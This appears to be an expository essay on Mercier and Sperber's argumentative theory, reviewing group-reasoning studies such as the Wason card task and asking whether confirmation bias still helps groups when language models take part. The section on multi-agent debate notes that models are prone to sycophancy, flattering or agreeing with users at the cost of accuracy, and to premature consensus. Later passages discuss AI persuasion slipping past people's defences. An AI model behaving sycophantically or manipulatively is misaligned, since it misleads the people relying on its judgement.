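# Does Confirmation Bias Still Help Groups Reason When a Language Model Joins the Discussion?

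## What the argumentative theory says about bias and groups

The argumentative theory of reasoning comes from cognitive science. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed in *Why do humans reason?* (2011) that the main function of human reasoning is to produce arguments that convince others and to evaluate their arguments. An older and more familiar view, which goes back to Descartes and Greek philosophy, treats reasoning as a way for a single thinker to reach truer beliefs and make better decisions.

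The two views differ on confirmation bias (also called myside bias), the tendency to look for and produce reasons for what one already believes and against what one rejects. It seems to affect everyone to some degree, including clever and open-minded people. The bias would be a serious defect in a tool for private inquiry, but Mercier and Sperber think we should expect it in a tool for arguing. They also hold that it helps a group whose members disagree and want the truth, because each member builds the case for one side and the others test it.

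The argumentative theory's account of how confirmation bias helps groups was developed for discussions between people. A large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text to write and answer arguments in ordinary language, can now help someone prepare for such a discussion, take part in it, or advise whoever makes the final decision. Whether the bias still helps then depends on which parts of the process the theory describes produce the benefit.

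### Why reasoning might have evolved for argument

Mercier and Sperber use "function" in the biologist's sense, to mean an effect that explains why a trait evolved and persisted. A trait can have several functions. Human feet serve for both running and walking, but their build suits walking better, which is good evidence that walking is their main function. Likewise, Mercier and Sperber think reasoning's main function is argument because its features suit argument best, though it also sometimes helps a person alone to correct a mistake or to plan. They use "reasoning" narrowly, to mean attending to a reason as a reason for some conclusion. Someone who hears a friend's voice in the next room and concludes at once that the friend is at home, without considering any reason for thinking so, is not reasoning in this sense.

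The evolutionary argument starts from the fact that humans rely on what others tell them far more than any other animal does. They generally benefit, because other people know things they don't. But speakers and listeners rarely have exactly the same interests, and speakers can benefit from misleading listeners. If listeners lost more than they gained, they would stop listening, and speakers would then have no reason to speak. Some animal signals are reliable because they are hard to fake. For example, only a strong stag can grow large antlers. Speech is easy to fake, because saying something false takes as little effort as saying something true.

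So listeners need some protection. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, gave that name to the checks people run on what others tell them. People check whether the source is competent and honest, and whether the content fits with what they already believe. Vigilance is compatible with a good deal of trust. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking down a crowded street, where people pass close to strangers without fear, largely because everyone watches where others are going and watches more closely if someone behaves oddly.

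When a claim clashes with what a vigilant listener believes, the safe response is to reject it, but he then misses any truth it contained, and the speaker fails to convince him. She can try to establish her authority, for instance by mentioning that she is a doctor. If she has no authority to show, she can give reasons. She can remind the listener of things he already believes, or add things he will accept on her word, and let him see that it would be incoherent to accept all this and still deny her conclusion.

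Sperber and colleagues give the example of two friends, Andy and Barbara, gossiping about a third, Steve. Andy remarks that Steve doesn't seem to have a girlfriend these days. Barbara believes he has one, but expects Andy to disagree if she tells him so, so she mentions instead that Steve has been going to New York a lot lately. Andy can then consider for himself what the trips suggest, without having to trust her about the girlfriend. Arguments let people who do not fully trust each other share information. Speakers get more of their messages accepted, and listeners gain true beliefs they would otherwise have refused. According to the argumentative theory, reasoning evolved because it benefits both speakers and listeners in this way.

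Mercier and Sperber concede that archaeology can offer little evidence for their theory, so they look for support in how people reason today. If reasoning is for arguing, it should work well when people argue and badly when they don't, and its typical faults should be those of someone arguing for a position. They accept that their hypothesis fails if the main features of reasoning turn out to fit some other function.

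### Production and evaluation

The argumentative theory divides reasoning into producing arguments for one's own view and evaluating other people's arguments, and it makes opposite predictions about the two.

A speaker who wants to convince a listener gains nothing by producing arguments for the listener's side, so her search for arguments should heavily favour her own. The search should also be lazy, as Mercier explains in *The Argumentative Theory* (2016) with the example of a couple choosing a flat. Sarah prefers one in Soho and Martin one in Brooklyn. Martin points out that Brooklyn would shorten his commute, Sarah answers that it would lengthen hers, and Martin replies that she goes to work only twice a week while he goes every weekday. He could have prepared for her objection, but she might have raised any of a dozen others, such as that she has had the longer commute for years, that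 the new route would take her through bad parts of town, or that she would have to travel at rush hour. It takes less effort for him to offer a passable argument and then respond to whichever objection she raises.

A listener has different incentives. Sarah should be demanding, because if she accepts poor arguments, Martin can convince her of anything. She should also be objective enough to recognise a strong argument for a conclusion she dislikes or from a person she does not trust, because she loses useful information if she rejects good arguments. The theory therefore centres on an asymmetry in which people are biased and lazy when they produce arguments but demanding and objective when they evaluate someone else's.

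There is fair evidence that people treat a claim differently depending on who they think made it. In one classic task, an experimenter has a rule in mind for making triples of numbers, gives 2, 4, 6 as an example, and lets participants propose more triples until they think they know the rule. Most propose triples that fit their own guess. Even when told to try to prove that guess wrong, fewer than one in ten manage to, according to the studies that Mercier and Sperber review. When the guess appears to come from somebody else, more people try to falsify it, and they abandon it more readily. This difference also counts against the explanation that people favour their own side because looking for counterexamples overloads working memory, because attacking another person's hypothesis takes just as much memory.

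The claim about evaluation is harder to establish. In a 1979 experiment, Lord and colleagues gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies of whether it deters crime, with nearly identical methods and opposite conclusions. Participants consistently judged the study that contradicted their view to be worse. This looks like biased evaluation, but Mercier and Sperber answer that the participants already had an opinion and were producing arguments to defend it, so the bias was in production. Mercier similarly explains cases in which an argument pushes people further from its conclusion. In his account, they evaluate the argument fairly, then think up objections that nobody is there to answer.

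That may be right, but the reply makes the asymmetry hard to test, because a critic can suspect that any unfair verdict will be counted as production. Mercier and Sperber admit that producing and evaluating arguments interfere with each other during a discussion. They defend the asymmetry partly by arguing that groups could hardly solve problems as well as they do if people were as biased in judging arguments as in making them. In 2016 Mercier still listed as an open question whether prior beliefs influence the first evaluation of an argument.

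### The claim about groups

Mercier and Sperber derive their defence of confirmation bias from this asymmetry. When a group has to choose between several solutions, each member could examine all of them impartially, but this is slow and people do it badly. Alternatively, each member could look mainly for arguments in favour of one solution and leave the testing to the other members. Mercier and Sperber call this a division of cognitive labour and consider it much more efficient. In *The Social Origins of Folk Epistemology*, Mercier (2010) estimates that it roughly halves each person's work when two people each favour one of two options. An unbiased person would have to find and assess arguments on both sides, whereas each of these two need only find arguments for their own option and assess arguments for the other. Members are also often better placed to argue for their own favourite, because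 they know things about it that the others do not.

The arrangement works under three conditions.

- The members disagree. Otherwise they all search on the same side, and nobody has a motive to test what the others find.
- They have a common interest in the truth. Sarah and Martin will both have to live in the flat. Mercier notes that people without any shared incentive have no reason to engage in constructive dialogue at all.
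- Good arguments can sway them. A group of people who each argue well and never budge gets no benefit from the arguing.

Mercier and Landemore, in *Reasoning Is for Arguing* (2012), describe how people test an argument. One person reasons from her opinion to an argument. A second person examines it from the standpoint of a different opinion and replies, and the first person then examines the reply. They call this a feedback loop and count a conversation as deliberation only if the loop is complete. Two actors who memorized and performed the transcript of a real debate would not be deliberating, because they would be relying on memory alone. A listener who treats each argument only as a prompt for the next rebuttal is not deliberating either, because the argument must have a real chance of changing the listener's mind.

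Even when all three conditions hold, the group settles on the best-supported answer anybody has offered, and that answer can be false. Mercier discusses a puzzle in which people read a description of a woman that strongly suggests she is a feminist, then tend to rate "feminist bank teller" as more probable than "bank teller". That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The description supplies an attractive reason for the mistake, and when nobody in a group has the correct answer, one member who offers that reason tends to persuade the rest. Mercier expects that a member who knew the correct answer and could explain it would prevail, though nobody had tested that case when he wrote. He also expects the benefit to shrink when some members hold much more power than others, or when speakers address an audience instead of each other.

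### Function and benefit are separate claims

Mercier and Sperber claim both that reasoning evolved for argument and that biased people reason well in groups that meet the three conditions. In *Collectivized Intellectualism*, Wald and Smith accept the second claim but reject the first. They agree with the older view that reasoning evolved to improve the individual's own beliefs and decisions, but they think it evolved to do so in groups. They compare this to wolves hunting in a pack. Each wolf hunts to feed itself and its young, and it catches larger prey with the pack than it could alone. Evolution can favour pack hunting simply because wolves that join in eat better, whether or not their packs outlast other packs.

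Wald and Smith grant that their view and the argumentative theory make nearly the same predictions about biases and groups. They object to the theory on historical grounds, arguing that early humans probably had few occasions to use reasons to overcome a listener's mistrust and many to improve beliefs together. Mercier thinks persuasion came first, because listeners could not evaluate arguments until somebody produced some. In his account, wary listeners would already have been rejecting too much, which put pressure on speakers to find ways to persuade them. Evidence from the distant past is too thin to settle the matter.

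A division of labour between biased arguers saves present-day groups effort, whatever first made people argue. Wald and Smith also describe a benefit that does not depend on persuasion. Long chains of reasoning magnify small early errors, and a second person who follows the chain will probably not make the same error in the same place. They compare this to running one calculation on several independent computers. The safeguard depends on the checkers not being prone to the same errors.

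The evolutionary claim does help predict when reasoning will fail. Mercier and Landemore borrow the philosopher Ruth Millikan's idea that a device has normal conditions, the ones it is adapted to. For a pen, these include writing on paper with the tip pointing down. Someone who tested human hands by asking people to walk on them would conclude that hands are badly made. Mercier and Landemore think psychologists made a similar mistake by testing reasoning mostly on people sitting alone, when it is adapted to conversation between people who disagree.

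### Conflict and dialogue

Real situations depart from those conditions to varying degrees. Mercier sorts them by how much people can respond to each other and how much opinions conflict. The conflict may be between people, between two intuitions that one person has, or between a belief and an argument strong enough to put it in doubt.

| | Little or no conflict | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning alone | A person with a firm opinion finds arguments for it and accepts even weak ones. | A person torn between intuitions goes with the one that has the most arguments ready to hand. |
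| Receiving an argument with no chance to reply | A weak argument meets a firm opinion. The person thinks up objections, and the argument fails or backfires. | A strong argument meets a firm opinion, or a decent one meets a loose opinion. The person moves towards its conclusion. |
| Discussion | Everyone agrees. Arguments for the shared view pile up without much scrutiny, and the view may harden. | People disagree. They produce and test arguments for each opinion, and the best-defended one, usually the best available, gains ground. |

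People mostly produce arguments in four of these six situations. They mostly evaluate other people's arguments in the other two, where a good argument convinces someone or people who disagree hold a discussion. Mercier expects the best results in these two.

People reasoning alone often fail to correct a firm opinion. For example, when told that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs $1 more than the ball, most people immediately think the ball costs ten cents. They find some support for that answer and stop, although the correct answer is five cents. People who are torn between options can also choose badly. Shoppers struggle to justify buying a gadget with fewer features at the same price, so they often buy the more complicated one and enjoy it less.

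The middle row covers newspapers, television and most psychology experiments on persuasion. If Martin texts Sarah his argument about the commute and then cannot reply, her objections go unanswered and she may end up more sure about Soho than before. A strong enough argument can still persuade people without dialogue. On puzzles like the bat and ball, people who were confident in their wrong answer are as likely to accept a written argument for the right one as people who were unsure.

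When people who already agree discuss a question, each offers new reasons for the shared view and nobody challenges it, so they all leave with more reasons than they brought. Their opinions become more extreme as a result, which psychologists call group polarisation. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has described this as a law of group behaviour. Mercier and Sperber object that it is specific to settings, such as some committees and experiments, where people have to debate something they already mostly agree on. Groups that start out divided often move closer together.

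Mercier and Landemore cite a study in which the same people took part in two kinds of discussion. After reading new information about a political issue, they discussed it with family and friends and learned more facts that supported their existing position. During an organised weekend of discussion with people who held other opinions, they learned more facts that supported the opposing side.

### Four cards

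The standard laboratory example of reasoning in groups is the Wason selection task, a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1966. Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show E, K, 4 and 7. Participants have to work out which cards they must turn over to find out whether every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other.

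The answer is E and 7. Only a card with a vowel and an odd number can break the rule, and the E might have an odd number behind it, while the 7 might have a vowel. The K does not matter because the rule applies only to cards with vowels. The 4 does not matter either, because no letter behind it could break the rule. People working alone usually choose E and 4, and only about one in ten gets the right answer, a much smaller share than when people work in groups.

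Mercier and Sperber attribute the choice of the 4 to a first intuition that favors the cards the rule mentions, not to confirmation bias. When researchers added a negation to the rule, so that a card with a vowel must *not* have an even number behind it, people still chose E and 4, which was now the correct answer. In their account, confirmation bias enters afterwards, when people look for reasons to justify the cards they have picked. People do much better when they have a motive to attack the rule. In one version the rule was a stereotype about a group of people, and participants who belonged to the group and found the stereotype unflattering gave more than 50% correct answers, compared with less than 20% in every other condition.

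Now suppose two people with different wrong answers discuss the problem. Nadia has picked E and 4, because the rule is about vowels and even numbers. Tom has picked only the 7, because an odd number with a vowel behind it would break the rule and the 7 is the only odd number he can see. Tom objects that the rule could still be true whatever letter is behind the 4, so Nadia would learn nothing from turning it over. She has no reply and drops the card. But she points out that, by Tom's reasoning, an odd number behind the E would break the rule too, and Tom agrees. They finish with E and 7, an answer neither had at the start, and neither had to look for flaws in their own reasoning.

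Small changes would have stopped Tom and Nadia from reaching the right answer. If both had chosen E and 4, neither would have questioned the 4. If Tom had stood to win a prize for getting his own answer adopted, he might have kept denying that the E mattered. If Nadia had decided Tom was cleverer and gone along with him, they would have settled on the 7 alone, which is wrong.

Mercier reports that groups sometimes reach the correct cards even when no member began with them, provided that the pieces of the answer, each with its proper justification, are spread among the members. Developmental psychologists call this "two wrongs make a right". *Why is dialogical solving of a logical problem more effective* (2011) reports a study in which 123 psychology students attempted the abstract version of the task, 59 of them alone and the rest in 32 pairs whose conversations were recorded.

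### Where a language model can sit

A language model can join a discussion like Nadia and Tom's at several points, and each affects a different part of the division of labour.

A language model can act as a private helper, supplying one member with arguments or objections before or during the meeting. The model then produces some of the arguments in that person's place, and a member who only reads out what it wrote comes close to the actors performing a transcript. As an opponent, it argues with a person directly, and can provide both dialogue and conflict to someone who would otherwise have been thinking alone. As a mediator, it summarises what the members have said and proposes statements they might all accept, so members may meet one another's arguments only in the model's wording. As an adviser to a judge, it helps someone who takes no side but has to decide between those who do, so its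 role is to help evaluate arguments. Finally, models can replace all the members, producing arguments and replies among themselves while people, if they are involved at all, read the result.

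## How well the theory's claim holds for human groups

Much of the evidence that groups reason well comes from the Wason selection task, the four-card puzzle that Nadia and Tom solved. The psychologists Moshman and Geil published the best-known group experiment on it in 1998. According to Mercier and Sperber, about 10% of people working alone found the right cards, compared with 80% of groups. Other authors who cite the experiment put the group figure at 70% or 75%, probably because they count different group conditions.

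Psychologists say that "truth wins" when one member who has the right answer convinces the rest by argument, but this cannot account for the whole gain. If each person has a one-in-ten chance of solving the task alone, a group of five has a 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, chance of including at least one solver. Groups that only adopted a member's correct answer would therefore succeed about 41% of the time. To reach 70% or 80%, many groups must work out an answer that no member had at the start, as Nadia and Tom did.

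### Argument and its rivals

Mercier and Sperber reject the idea that groups do well because members defer to whoever seems cleverest, rather than because of argument. They say that in the transcripts, most people change their answer only once somebody has thoroughly convinced them that it was wrong. Picking out the cleverest member would not help much anyway, since general intelligence correlates only 0.33 with success on the card task. It also seems unlikely that groups do well because people try harder in company. Decades of research have found that groups usually achieve less than one would expect from their members, and paying people for correct answers does not improve their performance on the card task.

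Confidence is a more serious rival explanation, because a confident member can win a group over whether or not she is right. Emmanuel Trouche, Emmanuel Sander and Mercier tested this in 2014 with a logic puzzle that people solved first alone and then in groups. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* (Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso, 2024) summarises the result: the exchange of arguments explained the groups' advantage better than the members' confidence did. Written arguments that win over even confident people also support this explanation, since nobody is there to sound confident.

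In one experiment, reported in *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?* (Maciejovsky and Budescu, 2007), people worked on the card task through competitive auctions, in which their interests conflicted, instead of the usual discussion. They learned as much as members of ordinary groups and applied some of what they learned to new problems. Maciejovsky and Budescu credit the pooling of information and the feedback that bidders got from their payoffs. Argument may still produce the improvement when people talk, but a gain on the card task alone does not prove that arguing caused it or that the members needed a common goal.

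### Five hundred online groups

*DeliData* (Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos, 2023), the largest collection of group discussions of the card task, shows a much smaller improvement than Moshman and Geil found. It contains 500 text conversations among 1,579 people. Each person submitted an answer alone, chatted with the group, usually for five to seven minutes, and then submitted a revised answer. The share of fully correct answers rose from 11% to 33%.

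Those percentages combine two very different samples. In a pilot, 53 volunteers from a university psychology department formed 18 groups, and correct answers rose from 19% to 57%. The other 482 groups were made up of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The table shows both alongside the laboratory results that Massolo and colleagues list, including a 2016 Japanese study by Mercier and colleagues.

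| Experiment on the card task | Correct alone | Correct in or after a group |
|---|---|---|
| Moshman and Geil, 1998 | about 10% | 70–80% |
| Maciejovsky and Budescu, discussion groups | 9% | 50% |
| Mercier and colleagues, Japan | 20% | 63% |
| Karadzhov and colleagues, psychology volunteers | 19% | 57% |
| Karadzhov and colleagues, online workers | 11% | 32% |

Discussion at least roughly tripled the success rate every time, but Moshman and Geil's groups did unusually well. Part of the difference comes from how the researchers measured success. DeliData's "group performance" is the average of the members' own revised answers, and members didn't have to agree. If two of four members end up with the right cards, the group counts as half a success, whereas an experimenter who required one joint answer might have recorded a full success.

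The online workers also talked less. Their conversations averaged about 28 messages of fewer than nine words each, compared with 39 messages in the pilot. Karadzhov and colleagues think the psychology volunteers were more dedicated. They had excluded 160 conversations that were too short, too poor or had too few active members, so these averages cover only groups that made some effort.

In 43.8% of the DeliData groups that finished with a correct answer, no member had started with one, so these groups found the answer together. Other groups must have included someone who started with the right cards but failed to convince everyone else. The groups had about three members, and 11% of people solved the task alone, so about 30% of groups would be expected to contain a solver. If every solver had convinced her whole group, those groups alone would have accounted for nearly all of the 33% of final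 answers that were correct. These human results are also a baseline for later work in which researchers replayed DeliData groups with language models.

The same conversations offer some of the best evidence that disagreement matters. In *The effect of diversity on group decision-making*, Karadzhov, Vlachos and Stafford (2024) counted how many different answers each group's members had given before they talked. Groups with more varied answers improved more, whether or not any of those answers was correct. Larger groups also improved more, but only because they tended to start with more answers. Group size did not improve the statistical model's predictions once the model included the variety of answers. This result is what the theory predicts, but nobody assigned people to varied or uniform groups, so something else about the varied groups might explain part of the difference.

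### Judging one's own argument as a stranger's

According to the theory, group members catch one another's mistakes but miss their own because of selective laziness, the tendency to examine one's own arguments less strictly than the same arguments from someone else. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, tested this by tricking people into judging their own written arguments as if they were someone else's.

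In the first experiment, 237 people solved five short logic problems online. For each problem, they picked one of five answers and explained why. They then saw every problem again, with a reminder of their answer and a different answer and explanation from "another participant". They could then change their answer. On one problem, the reminder showed an answer the participant had never chosen, and the answer and explanation attributed to someone else were the participant's own.

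When the researchers described the trick afterwards, 53% of participants said they had noticed it. Of those who had not, 56% rejected their own argument, more often when their original answer had been wrong (66%) than right (41%). A second experiment with 174 people gave nearly the same results, with 58% of those who missed the trick rejecting their own argument (69% of those who had been wrong and 43% of those who had been right).

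The second experiment also tested whether people do better simply because they see a problem twice. Participants first gave a quick, intuitive answer, then saw the same problem again and wrote an argument for their answer, which they could change. Most kept it, and they were about as likely to abandon a right answer as a wrong one. Seeing the problem again helped only when they thought they were judging someone else's argument.

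The percentages call for caution because they leave out everyone who noticed the trick, and people who had answered correctly were more likely to notice. *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, a report on the study in Discover magazine, mentions the sceptical reading that the remaining participants were just not paying much attention. Some of them may also have noticed and kept quiet. *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, which measured people's pupils in a study of similar tricks, concludes that many participants are not really blind to the switch. Trouche and colleagues checked one motive for silence by telling half the people in the second experiment that they would be paid whatever they answered, and this made no difference. Someone who recognised her own argument without saying so would probably be more inclined to accept it, so unreported detection may have made the effect look smaller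 than it is.

A different problem seems to me harder to dismiss on the theory's behalf.

The trick changed both whose argument it appeared to be and which answer the participant believed she had given. About four in ten of the people whose original answer was right rejected their own argument for it and kept a wrong answer they had never chosen. Some of the apparent strictness towards strangers may therefore be loyalty to whatever answer people think is theirs. Loyalty alone would not explain why they rejected wrong answers more often than right ones, though the people who had been right may also have already been better reasoners. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication, so the direction of the result deserves more trust than the exact percentages.

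### When the right answer is hard to demonstrate

The card task suits argument unusually well, because someone who understands the answer can explain it in a sentence or two. The psychologist Patrick Laughlin placed problems on a scale, from those with a demonstrably correct answer to matters of judgement or taste. The harder an answer is to demonstrate, the more members must hold it at the start for the group to adopt it. One member may be enough for a mathematical problem, while a question of taste may take two-thirds of the group.

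Even the answers to logic problems can be hard to demonstrate. Massolo and colleagues asked Argentine students whether the conclusions of eight short arguments followed from their premises. One argument was roughly that no writer is an actress and some famous women are actresses, so some writers are not famous women. The conclusion is true but does not follow, because the premises would still hold if every writer were a famous woman who did not act.

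Students working alone got 5.7 of the eight right on average, and groups of three to five got 6.1. The groups did better on valid arguments (81% versus 68%) but no better on invalid ones. On invalid arguments with believable conclusions, like the one about writers, they did worse than individuals (about 50% versus 61%). Massolo and colleagues suggest that everyone in the group believed the conclusion and looked for a way to make it fit the premises, and that several people were more likely to find one than a person working alone. The argumentative theory predicts much the same result when people agree.

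Massolo and Traversi (2025), in *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types*, studied how 24 groups reached their answers to deductive reasoning problems. They conclude that "truth wins" describes the groups best, since no group gave a right answer unless at least one member had given it beforehand. But when exactly one member had been right, the group adopted the right answer only 27% of the time.

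In a second study, Massolo and Traversi used arguments about abortion with the same logical forms. Groups again beat individuals, with 77% correct against 67%, but their decisions fit a majority rule better than "truth wins". They speculate that members tried to win each other over to a position on abortion instead of discussing the logic. The study is weak evidence about real disagreement, because 92% of the students were on the pro-abortion side and about two-thirds of the groups had no dissenter.

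Mercier's review reports that discussion improves performance on tasks outside logic, including detecting lies, forecasting economic and political events, diagnosing patients and deciding court cases. Discussion raises performance on these tasks to at most about 1.3 times the individual level, compared with up to about three times on problems with a demonstrable answer. In 2022, Mercier and Nicolas Claidière extended the comparison to large groups and found that discussion improved answers to factual questions as well as to logical and mathematical ones.

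Political questions are harder to score. In *Talking It Out With Others vs. Deliberation Within*, Landemore and Mercier (2012) defend public deliberation but accept that the evidence is mixed. Deliberative polls, in which a sample of citizens meets to discuss policy, can show that participants left better informed, but better-informed people do not necessarily judge better. The political theorists Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer argue that private reflection changes people's minds more than talking does. Landemore and Mercier think this objection is weak and cite a study in which opinions changed during the formal face-to-face discussions, though they concede that it does not prove that arguments caused the change.

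### Objections to the evolutionary story

Several critics accept that people have a confirmation bias but dispute what Mercier and Sperber infer from it. If the bias exists to help people win arguments, it should appear only when people reason. Michel and Peters (2020) argue in *Confirmation bias without rhyme or reason* that it also appears outside reasoning, which they think undermines the main evidence for the theory. They add that this broader bias need not be harmful.

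Mercier and Sperber anticipated part of this in 2011. They distinguish a person who searches for arguments for her own side from a person who never thinks to question a belief. For example, someone who remembers putting his keys in his trousers looks there first, which is usually sensible, and he isn't defending a position. They would not count such cases as biased reasoning, because no reasoning takes place. This reply protects the theory but makes its prediction harder to test, because a critic must first know which one-sided behaviour counts as biased reasoning.

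In 2020 the philosopher Sinan Dogramaci objected to an earlier step in the argument. The bias supports the proposed function only if people benefit from getting others to believe whatever they already believe, and he argues that this is false. Spreading a mistaken belief may do a person no good. Mercier and Sperber can answer that people who cooperate have to agree on goals and divide up duties, and that argument is a good way to overcome disagreement where nobody can give orders. A person who gets the group to adopt her plan often benefits. This answer works better for shared decisions than for factual questions with no practical consequences, such as whether Steve has a girlfriend.

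The philosopher Uwe Peters (not the Peters who wrote with Michel) proposed a different function in the same year. He thinks confirmation bias evolved because it helps people make the social world match their beliefs. A teacher convinced that a pupil is gifted may notice only signs of talent, give the pupil more attention, and so make the belief come true. Peters does not say that this is the bias's only function, so his account is compatible with Mercier and Sperber's.

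None of these objections touches the group results, which do not depend on what the bias originally evolved for.

### Objections to the group benefit

Confirmation bias would be a bigger problem for groups if people judged arguments as unfairly as they produce them. Trouche and colleagues accept that people check an argument only superficially when they agree with its conclusion, no matter who made it. How carefully people check an argument then depends on whether they like its conclusion, and authorship matters mainly because people nearly always agree with their own conclusions. Groups can still reason well if at least one member dislikes each conclusion and examines the case for it properly.

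Massolo and Traversi's abortion study allows a rough check. Students working alone accepted valid arguments about equally often for their own side (66%) and the other side (65%). They wrongly accepted 38% of the invalid arguments for their own side, but only 23% of those for the other. So they judged the other side's arguments better, as the theory predicts. But after discussion, they accepted 92% of the valid arguments for their own side and 75% of those for the other. Discussion in mostly like-minded groups seems to have helped people recognise good arguments for the shared view more than good arguments against it. The study used only two arguments of each kind, so the wording of a single one could have produced these differences.

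Distrust of the speaker might also distort judgement. Mercier and Sperber (2019) expect distrust to affect how much effort people put into understanding an argument, but not how they judge it once they have made the effort. They report an experiment in which people rated equally strong arguments from highly trusted and highly distrusted sources, and the source did not seem to affect the ratings. In a real discussion, people may not make that effort, since they can ignore a speaker they distrust.

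Pérez Zafrilla (2016), in *Is Deliberative Democracy an adaptive political theory?*, doubts that the theory suits moral and political debate. On his reading, people in Mercier's theory argue mainly to protect their reputations, so they will avoid criticising what their group approves of and may lie if it helps. A defender can reply that a trait's evolutionary function is not the same as a person's motive, just as people who enjoy food are not usually thinking about survival, so someone can sincerely argue for what she considers just. But when people are arguing for an audience's approval, they lack the common interest in the truth that the benefit requires, and Pérez Zafrilla is right to expect less from their discussion.

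The evidence also has a gap, because the experiments compare groups with individuals and never compare biased groups with less biased ones. Karadzhov and colleagues show that groups benefit from starting with different answers, but people who hold different answers can still look for reasons on both sides. Mercier and Sperber themselves attribute the usual mistake on the card task to a first intuition, and say that confirmation bias only keeps people from correcting it. The claim that one-sided search saves groups effort still rests mostly on the argument about dividing labour and on formal models of biased learners.

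### What critics should expect from a language model

Someone who rejects only Mercier and Sperber's evolutionary story can ask the same question about language models as they would, because it concerns what members of a group do for one another now. But she can't use their evolutionary reason to expect reasoning to go wrong when a person reasons with a machine, which is that reasoning is specially adapted to conversation between people who disagree. She has to rely on experiments with models instead.

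Critics who think people evaluate arguments unfairly already expect little from human groups outside logic puzzles. They should care more about whether a model evaluates arguments better than people do than about whether it preserves the group's division of labour. If the gains come from pooled information and feedback, as in the auctions, a model should help whenever it supplies an answer the group lacks or gives reliable feedback on members' errors, even if nobody argues for a side. Critics who doubt that confirmation bias contributes anything have no reason to object if a model makes people more even-handed, as long as people still start from different answers and check each other's reasons.

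## Three answers to whether the benefit transfers

People who accept that biased arguers reason well in groups disagree about whether the benefit remains when a language model joins the discussion. Some think it does, because it comes from a way of arguing that a machine can take part in. Others think it doesn't, because people can't check a machine's arguments the way they check each other's. A third group thinks it depends on the job the model does.

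### The benefit carries over

Nadia gives up the 4 card because Tom's objection is good and she has no reply. She would also have had no reply if a language model had raised it. On this view, a group benefits when its members make opposing arguments and check them, and neither task requires a human.

Pecher (2026) gives the most explicit version in *Social Reasoning in Machines*, a computer science dissertation at the University of Bath. He points out that a group of people can reason better than any of its members, even though the group is not itself an organism. He infers that the advantage lies in how the members interact, so a group of machines might have it too. The members must start from different views, hold them long enough for others to test them, criticise one another, and be able to change their minds.

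He thinks language models have a rough equivalent of each of these. Models with different designs and training start from different answers. A model that starts by defending an answer tends to keep defending it, because it writes each new word to fit the text so far. Models trained to follow instructions can also criticise an answer or revise their own.

Researchers study this with multi-agent debate, in which several models answer a question, criticise each other's answers and revise their own. These debates appear to reproduce some of the benefits of discussion between people, but the results vary widely between experiments. Pecher blames this on most researchers using large, similar models and encouraging them to cooperate, which removes the disagreement and hostile scrutiny that the argumentative theory requires.

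He hypothesizes that debates between models follow the theory. If so, models should judge other models' arguments more strictly than their own, valid criticism should lead to better answers, and the benefit should depend on variety among the models. He concludes from his experiments that the benefit probably "transcends biology".

A critic could reply that the members of a human group are organisms even if the group isn't, and that, according to the theory, the benefit comes from their evolved traits. But something other than evolution might produce the same behaviour. Barristers argue for whichever client hires them, and opposing barristers test each other's cases even if neither believes her own. A model could likewise argue for a side because somebody told it to.

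The model would also have to keep arguing for that side. Pecher acknowledges that models are prone to sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user even when this makes their answers less accurate, and to adopting the majority's view. A debate can then end in early agreement, and models that share a mistake may reinforce it.

Pecher's argument covers groups that contain only models. To extend it to groups that include people, we must also assume that people check a model's arguments about as well as they check one another's. The best case for this assumption comes from Mercier's work on why people are hard to fool.

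### Mercier on persuasive machines

Mercier set out his view in an early 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that runs a podcast. He thinks epistemic vigilance makes people hard to fool, and that when they are tired or distracted they mostly stop changing their minds instead of becoming gullible. His extreme example is the Korean War, when captors starved prisoners, kept them awake and made them read Mao for hours, but failed to turn them into communists.

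However, a strong enough argument can overturn a belief that someone cares deeply about. In the early twentieth century, Bertrand Russell, David Hilbert and others spent years trying to give mathematics simple logical foundations. Kurt Gödel then proved that this was impossible and, in Mercier's telling, they accepted it as soon as they read the proof. If people generally respond to arguments this way, a model should persuade them when its arguments are good, and rarely otherwise.

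Mercier told the interviewer he wasn't worried that language models would make public debate worse, though he said he didn't know much about them. He argued that there is already far more to read on any subject than anyone will read, so most extra articles will go unread. He also thinks the gap between an untrained writer and a professional journalist is larger than the gap between the journalist and the best possible model. He puts the most weight on who vouches for a claim and would lose their reputation if it were false. If convincing text became easy to produce and nobody trustworthy vouched for it, he expects people would change their minds less.

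In *Misinformation reloaded*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) similarly argue that most people see so little false news that AI would have to increase the appeal of false news 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news for false news to benefit more. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) conclude that the large effects people had predicted for the 2024 elections did not happen. Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, adds that people will trust models less if the models make up facts.

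Much of this concerns what reaches the public, so it applies only partly to a discussion. Someone who consults a model before a meeting is already paying attention to it, so the main obstacle Mercier describes is gone. Simon, Altay and Mercier also set aside as too speculative the possibility that chatbots could form relationships with people and then mislead them.

Another of Mercier's remarks to 80,000 Hours supports transfer more directly. He assumes that the philosopher Peter Singer would persuade far more of his readers if he could talk to each of them, because he could answer objections that his books leave out. A language model can have that kind of conversation with anyone who wants it. Readers whose objections would otherwise go unanswered can get replies and test those replies.

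### The benefit breaks down

Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, agrees with Mercier that people's defences against persuasion generally work, but he thinks language models may get past them without lying. He is motivated partly by a 2025 study of nearly 77,000 participants in which, on his reading, AI-generated messages changed attitudes more than human-written ones. He cautions that the study measured only short-term changes on particular topics.

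His argument begins with epistemic vigilance, which he describes as a search for reasons to doubt. Checking every claim thoroughly would take too much effort, so people provisionally accept a claim unless something about it or its source makes them suspicious.

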